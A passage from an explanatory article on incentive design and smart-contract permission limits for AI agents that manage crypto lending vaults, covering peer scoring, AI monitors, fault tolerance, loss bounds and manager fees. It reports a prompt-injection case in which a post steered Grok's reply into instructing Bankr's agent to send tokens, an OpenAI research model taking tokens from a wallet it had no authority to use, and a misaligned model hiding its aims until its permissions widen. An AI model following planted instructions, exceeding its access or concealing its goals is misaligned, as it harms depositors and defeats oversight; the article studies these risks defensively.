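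Knowing a model's bias more precisely can also allow a looser common cap. When any type can imitate any other and no bias is too large, the best cap is 1 − √((average bias)² + variance of bias). An average bias of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 again gives 0.776. If researchers could establish that the bias was exactly 0.2, the designer could raise the cap to 0.8.

### Scoring agents against each other

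With two or more agents, a designer can check one agent's report against another's. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states, adapted here to a lending vault. A market is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, both agents see a good sign. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees a warning. The vault should lend only if the market is safe, but both agents prefer to lend, so the one that sees the warning has a reason to hide it.

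The two kinds of agent hold different beliefs about each other. One that sees a warning is certain that the other saw a good sign. One that sees a good sign puts the chance that the other did too at 2/3. The mechanism scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report:

score = 2 × probability given to the other's actual report − sum of the squared probabilities.

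An agent that reports a good sign scores 7/9 if the other agent also reports one, and 1/9 otherwise. An agent that reports a warning scores 1 if the other reports a good sign, and −1 otherwise. If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw a good sign expects to score 5/9 by telling the truth and 1/3 by lying, and one that saw a warning expects to score 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. In both cases, honesty raises the expected score by 2/9.

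The full scheme also cancels the agents' private payoff from lending and forbids every action except the recommended one. The designer then multiplies the score until the reward for honesty outweighs any remaining gain from lying. A multiplier of M ÷ δ is enough, where M is the largest such gain and δ is the smallest score advantage of telling the truth. This method can support every rule that the agents are physically able to follow, for any finite set of types that hold different beliefs about the other agents.

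That sweeping result assumes that rewards are free and unbounded. This may be reasonable in training, where a reward is just a number used to adjust the model, but in a vault someone has to pay it. Suppose that lying could still bring an agent 10,000 USDC. The multiplier must then be 10,000 ÷ (2/9) = 45,000, and honest agents would receive an average of 30,000 USDC each per decision. Deducting a flat 25,000 from every payment would cut the average to 5,000 without changing the incentives. But an honest agent that saw a good sign would then have to pay in 20,000 whenever the other agent reported a warning, which happens a third of the time. The operator would need that money on hand, and similar beliefs would raise the multiplier, and so the stakes, even further.

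This theory also assumes that the reward is part of the deciding agent's payoff, whereas money goes to the operator. Permissions carry over to smart contracts more easily than rewards do, because a rejected transaction fails whatever the model's aims are.

The designer must also know what each type believes about the others. Honesty is only one equilibrium, so agents that coordinate might find another. Some evidence from language models still supports the approach. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and others in which a model that had lost accuracy through training to deceive regained most of it when trained on answers ranked by peer scores.

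### When a second AI sets the limits

A designer might have a weaker but better-understood model watch the agent and set its limits, instead of testing the agent. Bergemann and colleagues suppose that this monitor can detect the agent's bias but may have a bias of its own. The table uses their formulas to show the depositors' expected loss when the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and the agent is either unbiased or has a bias of 0.3. It assumes that the agent's ability is unlimited.

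| What the monitor controls | Loss, unbiased agent | Loss, agent with bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or fall back on a fixed action | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which actions the agent may take | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with full control of rewards steers every agent towards the monitor's preferred action. This greatly improves the choices of an agent with a bias of 0.3 but makes an unbiased agent's choices worse.

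Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of reward schedules that makes choosing the right schedule the best option even for a biased monitor. If the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the agent will want to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. These perfect incentives can still leave a system badly exposed to error. The agent never takes the extreme action in equilibrium, but if the monitor made an honest mistake of 0.05 about the bias, the agent would take it 5% of the time. To deter a monitor whose bias could be as large as 0.1, the extreme actions would have to lie above 1.56 or below −0.56, on a scale where 1 is the vault's entire deposits.

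### A faulty bidder in a liquidation auction

Suppose a lending protocol sells a borrower's collateral in a second-price auction. Three firms value it at 100, 90 and 50 (in thousands of USDC) and send agents to bid. The third firm's agent misplaces a decimal point and bids 500 instead of 50.

| | All bid truthfully | Third agent bids 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | First firm | Third firm |
| Price | 90 | 100 |
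| First firm's gain | 10 | 0 |
| Third firm's gain | 0 | −50 |
| Seller's revenue | 90 | 100 |
| Value of the asset to its new owner | 100 | 50 |

The first firm still can't do better than bid 100, because it could win only by bidding more than 500 and would then pay 500 for something worth 100 to it. Truthful bidding also remains best for the second firm. Yet the asset goes to the firm that values it least, and 50 of value is lost. Dominance protects the honest bidders' incentives but doesn't ensure an efficient outcome. The seller's revenue is unusually high, so a seller that watched only revenue would miss the problem.

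Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, used a similar auction to argue that designers need a stronger standard. A player is faulty if it does not act on its incentives for any reason, such as making a mistake, misunderstanding the rules or trying to wreck the mechanism. The definition therefore covers hijacked agents as well as malfunctioning ones. The designer and the non-faulty players know that at most k of the n players are faulty, but not which ones or what they will do.

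In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, every sound player i does best by taking its prescribed action aᵢ as long as the other sound players take theirs:

Uᵢ(aᵢ, others' prescribed actions, f) ≥ Uᵢ(x, others' prescribed actions, f)

for every alternative x, every possible group of up to k faulty players and everything, f, that they might do. With k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. With k = n − 1, it requires a dominant strategy. The second-price auction meets even that requirement, so Eliaz adds a condition on results: the outcome must remain one that the designer wanted when any k players depart from their prescribed actions. The auction fails this with a single faulty bidder.

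Eliaz proved that a designer can meet both conditions if there are at least three players and

k < n ÷ 2 − 1,

provided that the desired rule has two further properties. One is that the rule must choose any outcome that at least n − 1 players rank first. The other, k-monotonicity, says roughly that when a change in preferences removes an outcome from the chosen set, more than k players must have liked it at least as much as some alternative that one of them now prefers. The bound means that tolerating one faulty player takes at least five players, two take seven and three take nine.

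Eliaz applied the theory to giving away a single item. Each of five players names a recipient, and at most one player is faulty. If four or more name the same person, that person gets the item. If exactly three agree, their choice gets it unless the other two both name the same person, who is neither of them. In most other cases, nobody gets the item. A single faulty player cannot change the result when the other four agree.

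This procedure would not repair the liquidation auction, because it assumes that players know one another's values and that those who miss out want the item to go to whoever values it most. Neither is true of rival trading firms. Doghmi and Ziad, in *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies*, extended the theory to traders with incomplete information. But they assumed that information is non-exclusive, meaning that the other traders could together work out what any one trader knows, which excludes values known to only one firm. Eliaz's method is also sensitive to the chosen k. A mechanism that works with up to two faulty players may fail if the non-faulty players believe there is at most one.

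Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, distinguishes resilience from immunity. An arrangement is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can gain by deviating, and t-immune if no deviation by up to t players hurts the rest. In one of Halpern's examples, everyone at a bargaining table gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k because no group gains by leaving, but it is not 1-immune because a single player who leaves in confusion reduces everyone else's payoff to 0. The liquidation auction is not 1-immune either, since the third agent's error costs the first firm 10.

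An arrangement that is both k-resilient and t-immune is called (k, t)-robust, and some games have none. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic security for cryptocurrencies, calls robustness hard to achieve in practice. It cites a proof that no protocol is robust if any computer may crash and communication is necessary and costly.

### Paying for success when agents may fail

Some faults are predictable, at least on average. An agent may know that one in ten of its transactions fails, and a designer could use that figure if the agent had a reason to disclose it. Asking agents for their success rates is not enough, because if a contract picks whoever claims the highest rate and pays a fixed fee for success, every agent will claim 100%.

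Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, solved the problem for a single task by making the payment depend on the result. Each agent reports its cost c and its probability of success p. If success is worth V, the task goes to the agent with the highest reported surplus, p × V − c. If the winner succeeds, it receives V minus the best surplus available without it, and if it fails, it must pay that surplus.

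In their example, V is 210.

| Agent | Cost | Probability of success | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

Agent 3 wins. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so after costs it gains 19 on average, which is what it adds over agent 2. If agent 1 won by claiming a success rate of 95%, it would receive 81 if it succeeded and pay 129 if it failed. At its true rate of 50%, it would lose 54 on average after costs.

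The rule gives an agent a reason to report its success rate honestly, but it does not ensure that the agent knows that rate. Suppose agent 3 believes that it succeeds 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%. Its real surplus is 66, so the task should have gone to agent 2, and the mistake reduces expected value by 44. Agent 3's average loss is also 44. The operator therefore bears the whole expected cost of the agent's overconfidence and has good reason to measure the agent's failure rate, provided that someone can collect the fine.

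Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, adapted the rule to a market in which companies compete to have their language models answer queries. They allow for errors in a company's forecast of its model's success and in the evaluator's judgement of the answer. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy if rivals' bids reveal nothing new about how the evaluator will judge the company's answer. But companies report the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer rather than the probability that it is right. The best model no longer always wins, although Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. They suggest that each company keep a prefunded reserve to cover its fines.

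Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks depend on one another, no mechanism can guarantee honest reports as a dominant strategy, voluntary participation, an efficient assignment and no loss for the buyer all at once. An agent might, for example, have to withdraw funds from one market before it can lend them in another. The same result holds when tasks are valuable only in combination. If two agents each control one half of a job worth x, each can claim to add nearly x, and the buyer may pay almost twice what the job is worth. Porter and colleagues left irrational and malicious failures to later work and called them the hardest kind.

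### Adding a fallibility term

In June 2026, a post on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, asked whether incentive analysis should include a "fallibility term", meaning a real chance that a participant does not play its best response. A leak of an AI coding tool's source code prompted the question. By one rough estimate, less than 2% of that code called the model and decided what to do, while much of the rest constrained the model. The post offers no formula or theorem. Eliaz had suggested a similar idea in 2002, a model in which each player is faulty with a small probability ε, and had noted how hard it is to say what a faulty player might do.

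The simplest version replaces a player's expected payoff with

(1 − ε) × payoff if the rival is sound + ε × payoff if the rival is faulty.

This does not change how to bid in a second-price auction. Truthful bidding is best against every set of rival bids, so it is best against any mixture of them. The forecast of the outcome does change. If the third firm's agent makes its 500 bid in 1% of such auctions, the average loss is 0.5, or 500 USDC per auction.

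Where honesty depends on beliefs about rivals, the contract term also changes the incentives. In the earlier auction, two bidders have values anywhere from 0 to 100 and the winner pays half its report. A bidder with a value of 80 did best to report 80 when its rival was truthful and its rival's agent always worked. Suppose instead that the rival's agent is truthful when it answers but fails to answer one time in five, and that the contract counts each failure as a bid of zero. The bidder now gains 33.6 on average by reporting 80 and 34.2 by reporting 67.5, so the rival's faults give it a reason to underreport even if its own agent works perfectly.

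A single error rate is still too crude. The older models in the bidding experiments mostly bid slightly too low, which often does no harm. If the first firm's agent had bid 95 instead of 100, it would still have won at a price of 90. The damage comes from rare, large errors, which short experiments can easily miss. Error rates also jumped when researchers reworded the rules, so an ε measured under one prompt may not apply under another.

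Hijacking cannot be modelled with a fixed probability, because the attacker chooses when it happens. An attacker who stood to receive the sale proceeds could make the third agent bid 500 and then bid 499 from another account. The third firm would pay 499 for an asset worth 50 to it, losing 449 instead of 50. Eliaz's worst-case standard suits this threat better than an average does.

Another question in the forum post was whether the blockchain itself could enforce an agent's permissions, so that the limit and the action fall under the same rules. A contract that rejected any bid above 60 from the third agent would have let the first firm win at 90, whether a misplaced decimal point or an attacker caused the bid of 500. It would also have blocked a correct bid of 110 if the asset had been worth that much to the third firm.

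## Contract limits on what an agent can do with a vault

A vault contract can restrict an agent's transactions, just as a cap restricts its bids. The actions the contract allows are the agent's permission set. The theory above deals with how wide that set should be, but the vault's builders must also make the contract enforce it.

### One transaction, check by check

Suppose a vault holds 50 million USDC. Its agent wants to withdraw 500,000 from one lending market, exchange it for USDT (another token that tracks the dollar) and lend the USDT in a second market. A well-protected vault might apply these checks:

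| Check | Rule in this vault | Proposed transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The vault must not be paused | Not paused |
| Target | Only listed markets and exchanges | Two listed markets, one listed exchange |
| Function | Only withdraw, swap and deposit, with the vault as recipient | One of each, all for the vault |
| Amount | At most 600,000 per transaction | 500,000 |
| Price tolerance | The swap must return at least 99% of the value at the reference price | 99.7% |
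| Rate limit | At most 1 million per hour | 300,000 moved earlier, so 800,000 in total |
| Timelock | Two days' wait before a new market joins the list | Second market joined last month |

The transaction passes. The timelock does not hold it up, because the wait applied to the earlier decision to add the second market.

In Aera, a vault system that Gauntlet built and operates, an owner sets each vault's limits, and one or more guardians act within them. A guardian can be a firm, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Many other products use "guardian" for a role that can only pause. According to Gauntlet's *Guardian Model*, a guardian submits operations in batches, and the contract checks each operation against that guardian's list of permitted calls.

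Further checks run in add-on contracts called hooks. Gauntlet's *Aera V3 Hooks* describes hooks that run before and after the whole batch, and others that do so for each operation. A hook before a swap can compare the minimum amount the vault would accept with a price feed, and one at the end can check that no market holds more than its permitted share. If any check fails, the whole batch fails. In the example, if the deposit into the second market failed, the 500,000 USDC would still be in the first one.

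An hourly limit like the one in the table would need its own hook. An earlier Aera contract, whose code is on Etherscan, instead combined a list of permitted functions with a minimum daily value. A limit on losses lets an agent trade a lot as long as it trades well, while a limit on volume also restricts good trades.

### How a Merkle root commits a vault to a list

Storing a long list of permitted calls on a blockchain is expensive, so Aera stores a single 32-byte number, called a Merkle root, that commits the vault to the whole list. The root is computed using hashes, the digital fingerprints also used in sealed bids.

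Suppose the list has four calls. The owner hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes the results in pairs:

left = H(h₁, h₂)

right = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(left, right)

To make the third call, the agent submits it together with h₄ and *left*. The contract hashes the call to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get *right*, and combines *left* with *right*. If the result equals the stored root, the call is on the list. If the agent changes the recipient's address by even one character, h₃ changes, the result no longer matches the root, and the contract rejects the call. A proof needs only 10 hashes for a list of 1,000 calls and 20 for a list of a million.

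The protection depends on which details go into each hash. Permission to call a token's transfer function would let an agent pay anyone, unless the entry also fixes the recipient. The *ManagerWithMerkleVerification* code on Etherscan, from another vault system, hashes the target contract, the function, any addresses in the call and whether the call sends the blockchain's own currency. It leaves out amounts, so something else has to limit them. If an entry covered the full call, including the amount, the agent could make only that exact call. Lido, a staking provider that also offers vaults, supports both shortened and extended entries. Aera can store settings for its hooks in the list, so one guardian might have a price tolerance of 0.5% for one token and 2% for another.

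Each Aera guardian has its own root. A vault could therefore let one agent rebalance and another only pause or withdraw, and an attacker who took over one would not gain the other's permissions. Someone who stole a guardian's key could do only what that guardian's list allows, whereas an ordinary blockchain key, as Algithami points out, gives whoever holds it all of the key's powers.

The root does not bind the owner, who can replace it. Gauntlet's *Security* acknowledges that depositors must trust the owner to set safe limits. If one firm controls both the owner's key and the agent, the list protects depositors against a faulty or hijacked agent but gives them little protection against the firm. A timelock on changes to the list reduces this risk. In the vaults described in Superform's *Merkle trees*, a manager proposes a new root on-chain and can activate it only after a delay.

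### Gauntlet's case for keeping people in charge

Gauntlet has not given its own AI agent, Aria, a guardian's powers over its vaults. He and Chitra reported in August 2026 that Aria, which started work early that year, had by then:

- triaged more than 450 alerts about matters such as price movements, heavy borrowing and loans close to liquidation;
- reviewed more than 200 proposed code changes;
- contributed to work that included 61 code changes accepted after human approval.

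Aria's production changes need one or two human approvals, and signing keys stay in a protected enclave, outside the text that the model processes. Counts of Aria's workload don't show how many alerts it misjudged, so they are weak evidence about whether it could run a vault alone.

He and Chitra give four reasons against automating the whole job. Gauntlet already requires several people to sign any consequential action and sees no reason to exempt software. Crypto markets can change within a single block, and models trained on calm conditions are most likely to fail when the stakes are highest. Some collateral depends on legal documents and company finances that no blockchain records. Finally, a failed experiment in a vault loses deposits, whereas a website can test a bad design on some of its visitors with little harm.

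The second reason also counts against human approval, because people can't respond within a block either. Gauntlet sells vault management and owns Aera, so it benefits if customers decide that agents need both expert supervision and a permission system.

The company plans to let agents act as guardians with narrow permissions, perhaps one kind of rebalancing on one vault, and to widen those permissions as the agents perform well. He and Chitra say a curator would then ask "what exact action set has this agent earned?" A good record is evidence that an agent is free of ordinary faults that show up often. It is weaker evidence that a model doesn't have different aims, because such a model might behave well until its permissions are wide enough to be worth abusing. He and Chitra also list rigorous evaluation among the unsolved problems.

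### How much a bad agent can lose

Limits allow a vault's owner to calculate a worst case without predicting the agent's behaviour. Let V be the vault's value, r the largest share of it that the agent can move per hour, and T the number of hours from the first bad transaction until a pause takes effect. If everything the agent moves is lost, then

maximum loss = r × V × T.

A $50 million vault with a 2% hourly limit and a pause after three hours can lose at most 0.02 × $50 million × 3 = $3 million. This maximum is the same whether the loss comes from theft, a misaligned model or a misplaced decimal point.

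How much an agent can move under an hourly limit depends on how the contract measures the hour. A rolling limit allows at most $1 million in any 60 minutes, but a limit that resets on the hour lets an agent move $1 million at 12:59 and another $1 million at 13:00.

| Time until the pause | Most the agent can move, rolling limit | Most the agent can move, hourly reset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1 million | $2 million |
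| 3 hours | $3 million | $4 million |
| 24 hours | $24 million | $25 million |

An Aera pause takes effect within one block, so most of T is the time people or monitoring programs need to notice the problem. Under a rolling hourly limit, cutting the response from an hour to ten minutes doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, because the agent can use the whole allowance at once. With a per-minute limit, the faster response would reduce it.

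The bound fails if the vault uses leverage. Suppose the vault has posted $10 million of collateral for a $7 million loan, and the lender can force a sale once the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. The collateral can lose 12.5% of its value before the lender can force a sale. If the agent withdraws $1 million of collateral, it uses only one hour's allowance, but a fall of less than 3% in the value of the remaining $9 million would then let the lender force a sale.

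The limit also fails if one permitted call can expose more than the limit counts. On many blockchains, an account can approve another contract to take its tokens later. Granting the approval moves no tokens, so a limit on transfers would not count it. Aera rejects any batch that leaves such an approval in place. An attack on the protocol KelpDAO, which did not involve an AI agent, shows how much one authorised call can release. In April 2026, an attacker compromised the one outside signer that the system relied on and took $292 million from KelpDAO's escrow in a single transaction. The security firm Runtime Verification found that the contract had worked as designed.

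The price feed must also be accurate. If it values a $2 token at $1, an hourly allowance of $1 million lets tokens worth $2 million leave the vault.

The pause works only if someone holds the key, notices the problem and can block every route by which funds could leave. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how little time that person may have. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers misused an internal AI tool on their way to the exchange's signing systems. According to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, they moved 233 million XRP tokens from five wallets in four minutes and could still transfer some funds after Binance halted withdrawals. Binance is a company with its own wallets, not a vault, but a vault's pause would also fail to stop transfers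 through any route it left open.

Even if all these conditions hold, the formula covers only money that leaves through the agent's own transactions. *Security Considerations for Vault Curators*, a guide from the large lending network Morpho, describes an older type of vault whose caps restricted curators and allocators but not outsiders. If a listed market had a faulty price feed, an attacker could take far more than the cap, even if the cap was zero. Morpho's newer vaults avoid this problem when they lend directly to Morpho's markets.

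These limits can fail if the code that enforces them has bugs. In a review of Aera, Eric Wang found a high-severity flaw that would have let a guardian bypass the daily loss limit and extract funds. Aera's developers have fixed it, and Gauntlet reports no successful attacks on the protocol since its launch.

### A permitted trade at a false price

Suppose the agent tries to spend 500,000 USDC on a token really worth 1 USDC. The contract requires the trade to return at least 99% of the tokens that the money would buy at the price feed's current price. If the feed is correct, the vault must receive at least 495,000 tokens, so the trade can lose at most 5,000 USDC. At that rate, an agent that used its whole allowance on bad trades for three hours would lose $30,000 instead of $3 million.

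Now suppose someone has pushed the token's price up to 1.25 in a thinly traded market and the feed has followed it.

| | Correct feed (1.00) | Manipulated feed (1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that 500,000 USDC should buy | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Minimum that the contract accepts | 495,000 | 396,000 |
| Result if the vault would receive 397,000 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Loss that the contract records (USDC) | None | 3,750 |
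| True loss (USDC) | None | 103,000 |

A daily loss limit based on the same feed would also miss almost all of this loss. The contract accepts the trade whether the agent is honest and relies on the same false price as the contract, or its operator is working with whoever moved the market.

Lending has a similar weakness. Morpho's guide warns that a vault will lose assets if it lends in a market whose price feed overstates the value of the collateral, because the market will fail to liquidate bad loans in time. The price tolerance does not prevent this, since a deposit involves no swap.

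Mancino and Pennella list several defences, including averaging prices over time, combining several sources and rejecting old data. Lido's *Oracle* describes a contract that compares each new price with the previous report and limits how often reports can arrive. A rule that flagged changes of more than 10% would catch the jump to 1.25, but it would also flag a real crash, when selling is most urgent.

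### What tight limits and delays cost

Suppose the $50 million vault has $10 million in a market that will freeze in three hours. The agent spots the danger immediately, but it can withdraw only $3 million in time under its limit. If the remaining $7 million loses 40% of its value, depositors lose $2.8 million, almost as much as a thief could have taken under the limit.

kpk's rule-based agent moved 20% of liquidity within seconds. Under a 2% hourly limit, it would have needed ten instalments over nine hours.

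If one limit has to serve both purposes, the owner can compare the two risks. Let p be the yearly chance that an attacker hijacks the agent and uses its full allowance, q the yearly chance that the vault needs a fast exit, and d the share of stranded money that the vault would lose. Assume that either event lasts three hours. Raising the three-hour allowance by $1 then adds p dollars to the expected yearly loss from hijacking and takes q × d dollars off the expected yearly loss from a slow exit. With invented values of 1% for p, 5% for q and 40% for d, the extra dollar costs 1 cent and saves 2 cents, so a looser limit would be better. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p for AI agents.

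Setting separate limits for separate actions often works better. Withdrawing USDC from a market into the vault's own idle balance is much safer than lending it somewhere new, so an agent could have a large allowance for withdrawals and a small one for new lending. If a false alarm left $10 million idle for a day, depositors would lose about $1,370 of interest at a 5% annual rate. kpk's separate agents for rebalancing and exits fit this approach. It works less well if leaving a market means selling a token during a panic, since a 3% discount on $10 million would cost $300,000.

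Timelocks involve a similar trade-off. Morpho recommends a three-day delay before a vault adds a market, but in its older vaults, forcibly removing an illiquid market is also delayed. In its newer vaults, an allocator can still send money to a lending connection (an "adapter") while its removal is pending, and the vault loses that money when the removal takes effect. A faulty agent could do this by accident. Morpho tells curators to cut the relevant caps to zero before removing an adapter. The general remedy is to delay changes that add risk and let changes that reduce it take effect immediately.

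Pausing a vault can also do harm, because any guardian can pause an Aera vault but only the owner can restart it. An agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked could therefore stop every other guardian from acting, including one that was trying to leave a failing market. Depositors can still withdraw from a paused Aera vault, as long as the vault has the cash to pay them. In an October 2025 audit of a different vault, OpenZeppelin (2025) warned that pausing it also blocked transfers of existing shares and could lock users into their positions. In response, the developers reduced what the pause blocked.

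### Two hijacked agents

Publicly documented hijackings of crypto agents include two small losses that did not involve vaults. In March 2025, an attacker gained access to the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports, citing the agent's maintainer, that AIXBT lost about 55 ether from one of its wallets before the team paused the panel and changed the keys.

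In the second case, a public post tricked two AI systems into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to the post with text that contained an instruction. Bankr's agent, which carries out crypto transactions in response to posts, followed that instruction.

Bankr had once blocked commands from Grok's replies to prevent this. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that the latest version of the agent lacked the block. Bankr restored it afterwards, and its developer said 80% of the money had been returned. The wallet's permissions were also too broad. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a membership token had expanded what the wallet could transfer.

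A contract that let each wallet pay only a few listed addresses would have stopped both transfers, provided the attacker could not edit the list. The limit would have applied whether the instruction came through a control panel or a public post, and whether or not an update had removed a filter from the agent's software.

Agents can also exceed their authority without being attacked. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an OpenAI research model that needed tokens to test a trading app and took them from a wallet it had no authority to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. The model was pursuing its assigned task, so a filter for hostile instructions would not have stopped it. Denying the model access to the wallet's key would have prevented the spending.

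### Bad choices among permitted actions

A contract can enforce these limits by checking only the transaction. Enforcement does not require information about the agent's goals or type, its likely response to a fine, or whether anyone is steering it.

Because the contract's checks do not depend on motive, they also cannot distinguish good choices from bad ones within the limits. Suppose an agent may lend in two markets, one paying 5% against sound collateral and the other paying 9% against a token that could collapse. Cheating by the operator, misaligned aims, an error or a hijacking could each lead the agent to choose the second, and the loan would pass every check in the table. The owner could remove the riskier market from the list, but the vault would then be unable to lend there when the return justified the risk.

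Contract limits also can't make an agent act. An agent that left the whole $50 million idle would break no rule, but depositors would lose about $6,850 a day at 5% interest. They could lose far more if an agent crashed as a market began to fail. Gauntlet's security documentation excludes the quality of the strategy from what the contracts guarantee, and notes that active management stops if the guardian goes offline.

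## Performance fees and risk-taking by vault managers

Whether a vault makes the 5% loan against sound collateral or the 9% loan against a fragile token may depend on how its manager is paid. The manager here is whoever collects the fee, such as a curator or an agent's operator. Suppose the fee is 10% of gains and the risky loan has about a 3.7% chance per year of losing everything, so the extra interest only just compensates for the risk. For every 100 USDC lent, the manager earns 0.50 from the safe loan and an average of 0.87 from the risky one. Depositors expect to end the year with 104.50 from the safe loan and 104.13 from the risky one.

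### A share of gains but not of losses

Let N be the number of shares in the vault, P the current price per share, and H the high-water mark, which is the previous peak in that price. With a fee rate f,

fee = f × N × max(P − H, 0).

In the first example, the vault's share price rose from 1.25 to 1.30 USDC, so the fee is 0.1 × 808,000 × 0.05 = 4,040 USDC. If the price had fallen to 1.20 instead, the manager would have earned no fee but owed nothing. The high-water mark would then have kept the fee at zero until the price passed 1.25 again, so depositors would not pay twice for the same gain.

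A call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, pays off in the same way. The manager in effect holds a free option on a fraction f of the vault, with H as the fixed price. Options become more valuable as the asset becomes more volatile. In a vault worth 100 with a 20% fee, a strategy that always gains 4 pays the manager 0.80. A strategy that gains 20 or loses 12 with equal probability has the same average gain, but it pays the manager 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. The manager's average fee rises to 2, and the extra 1.20 comes from the depositors.

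Mancino and Pennella warn that the usual performance fees of 5–20% can encourage short-term risk-taking. Morpho allows curators to charge up to 50% of a vault's yield. Slashing could make curators share in losses, but Mancino and Pennella found meaningful slashing in few of the vault systems they surveyed.

Hedge funds have charged fees of this kind for decades. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) found that over 22 years the funds collected about 50% of investors' combined gains, although their contracts specified about 20% on average. One reason is that a loss in one fund does not reduce the fee in another. If one fund gains 10 and another loses 6, a 20% fee on the first fund takes 2, which is half the combined gain of 4. Investors also chased past returns, and funds that had fallen below their high-water marks often closed, so their investors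 could not recover their losses there without paying new performance fees.

A flat fee on assets would remove the option-like payoff from the contract, but managers would still have a reason to gamble if high yields attract deposits. Zbandut and Goldstein (2025), in *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit*, write that many depositors look at a vault's headline yield without fully adjusting for risk, which lets riskier vaults charge more. Among eight large curators, the average share of fees kept as revenue ranged from under 3% at Steakhouse and Yearn, which ran near cost, to about 16% at R7. This spread does not prove gambling, since active strategies take more work.

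### Curators with a stake in the borrower

A performance fee gives the manager some reason not to divert the vault's income, but a stake in a borrower can outweigh it. Suppose a manager owns 30% of a company that wants to borrow 10 million USDC from the vault, and lends to it at 6% when the market rate is 7%. The vault earns 100,000 USDC less in interest each year. At a 10% performance fee, the manager loses 10,000 USDC in fees but gains 30,000 USDC through its stake in the company.

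In general, the curator profits from such a deal whenever its stake in the borrower exceeds the fee rate. If the vault is far below its high-water mark, the curator has no fee to lose, so any stake is enough. A higher fee rate would reduce this conflict, but it would also make the option in the fee more valuable, so no single rate addresses both problems.

Mancino and Pennella suggest tracking how much of a vault's money goes to strategies that its curator owns, and how those strategies perform compared with others. They also suggest measuring how long a curator takes to leave a market after public signs of trouble. Zbandut and Goldstein report that some curators split their fees with the platforms that distribute their vaults, or with exchanges and custodians, and that nobody has systematic data on these deals.

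### A manager with no skill

Suppose a manager with no skill puts a vault's 100 USDC on a fair bet, which returns 110 with probability 1/1.1 (about 91%) and nothing otherwise. On average the bet neither makes nor loses money. With a 20% fee:

- manager's expected fee = (1/1.1) × 2 = 1.82
- depositors' expected value = (1/1.1) × 108 = 98.18

The manager can repeat the bet every year, and the vault has a (1/1.1)¹⁰, or about 39%, chance of surviving ten years. Until the vault collapses, depositors see a return of 8% every year after fees.

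A good record is weak evidence of skill when managers can produce one by risking a rare, large loss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 managers can earn 10% a year without risk, while the other 900 make a bet each year that gains 10% with probability 10/11 and otherwise loses everything. After ten years, all 100 skilled managers and about 347 of the others have perfect records, so a depositor who picks one of these at random has a 22% chance of getting a skilled manager. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, an article in the *Journal of Finance*, likewise notes that steady gains offset by very rare, large losses are especially good at disguising luck as skill.

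A manager can gamble with a vault's funds without appearing to. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) showed that managers without superior information can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior investment performance. An earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), shows how to do this in ordinary financial markets. Suppose a vault holds 100, and its manager sells 110 options that each pay the buyer 1 if some price falls below a set level. If the chance of this is 1/11, each option sells for about 0.09, and the manager collects 10. The vault now holds 110, just enough to pay every buyer. It keeps the full amount if the price stays above the set level and loses all of it if the price falls below.

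In the working paper's theorem, an unskilled manager is one who has no strategy that beats a benchmark on average. The contract may base fees on the whole history of returns, but it can never require the manager to pay money in. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the factors by which a skilled manager beats the benchmark in each year, all at least 1. Foster and Young prove two things:

1. An unskilled manager can reproduce that exact record with probability at least 1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T), without knowing how the skilled manager achieved it.
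2. The unskilled manager's expected fee, as a share of the expected value of the fund, is at least as high as the skilled manager's.

The two managers can still earn different amounts under the theorem. In one example, a $100 million fund charges 2% of assets and 20% of gains for ten years. A skilled manager who beats a 5% safe return by 10% every year earns over $80 million, while the mimic's expected earnings are somewhat more than $40 million.

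In the published article, Foster and Young conclude more broadly that no compensation mechanism can separate the two groups using past returns alone. Their holdings might still distinguish them. Foster and Young also point out that a manager who sincerely mistakes luck for skill will collect the same fees as a fraud and expose investors to the same losses.

### Clawbacks, deferred fees and the manager's own money

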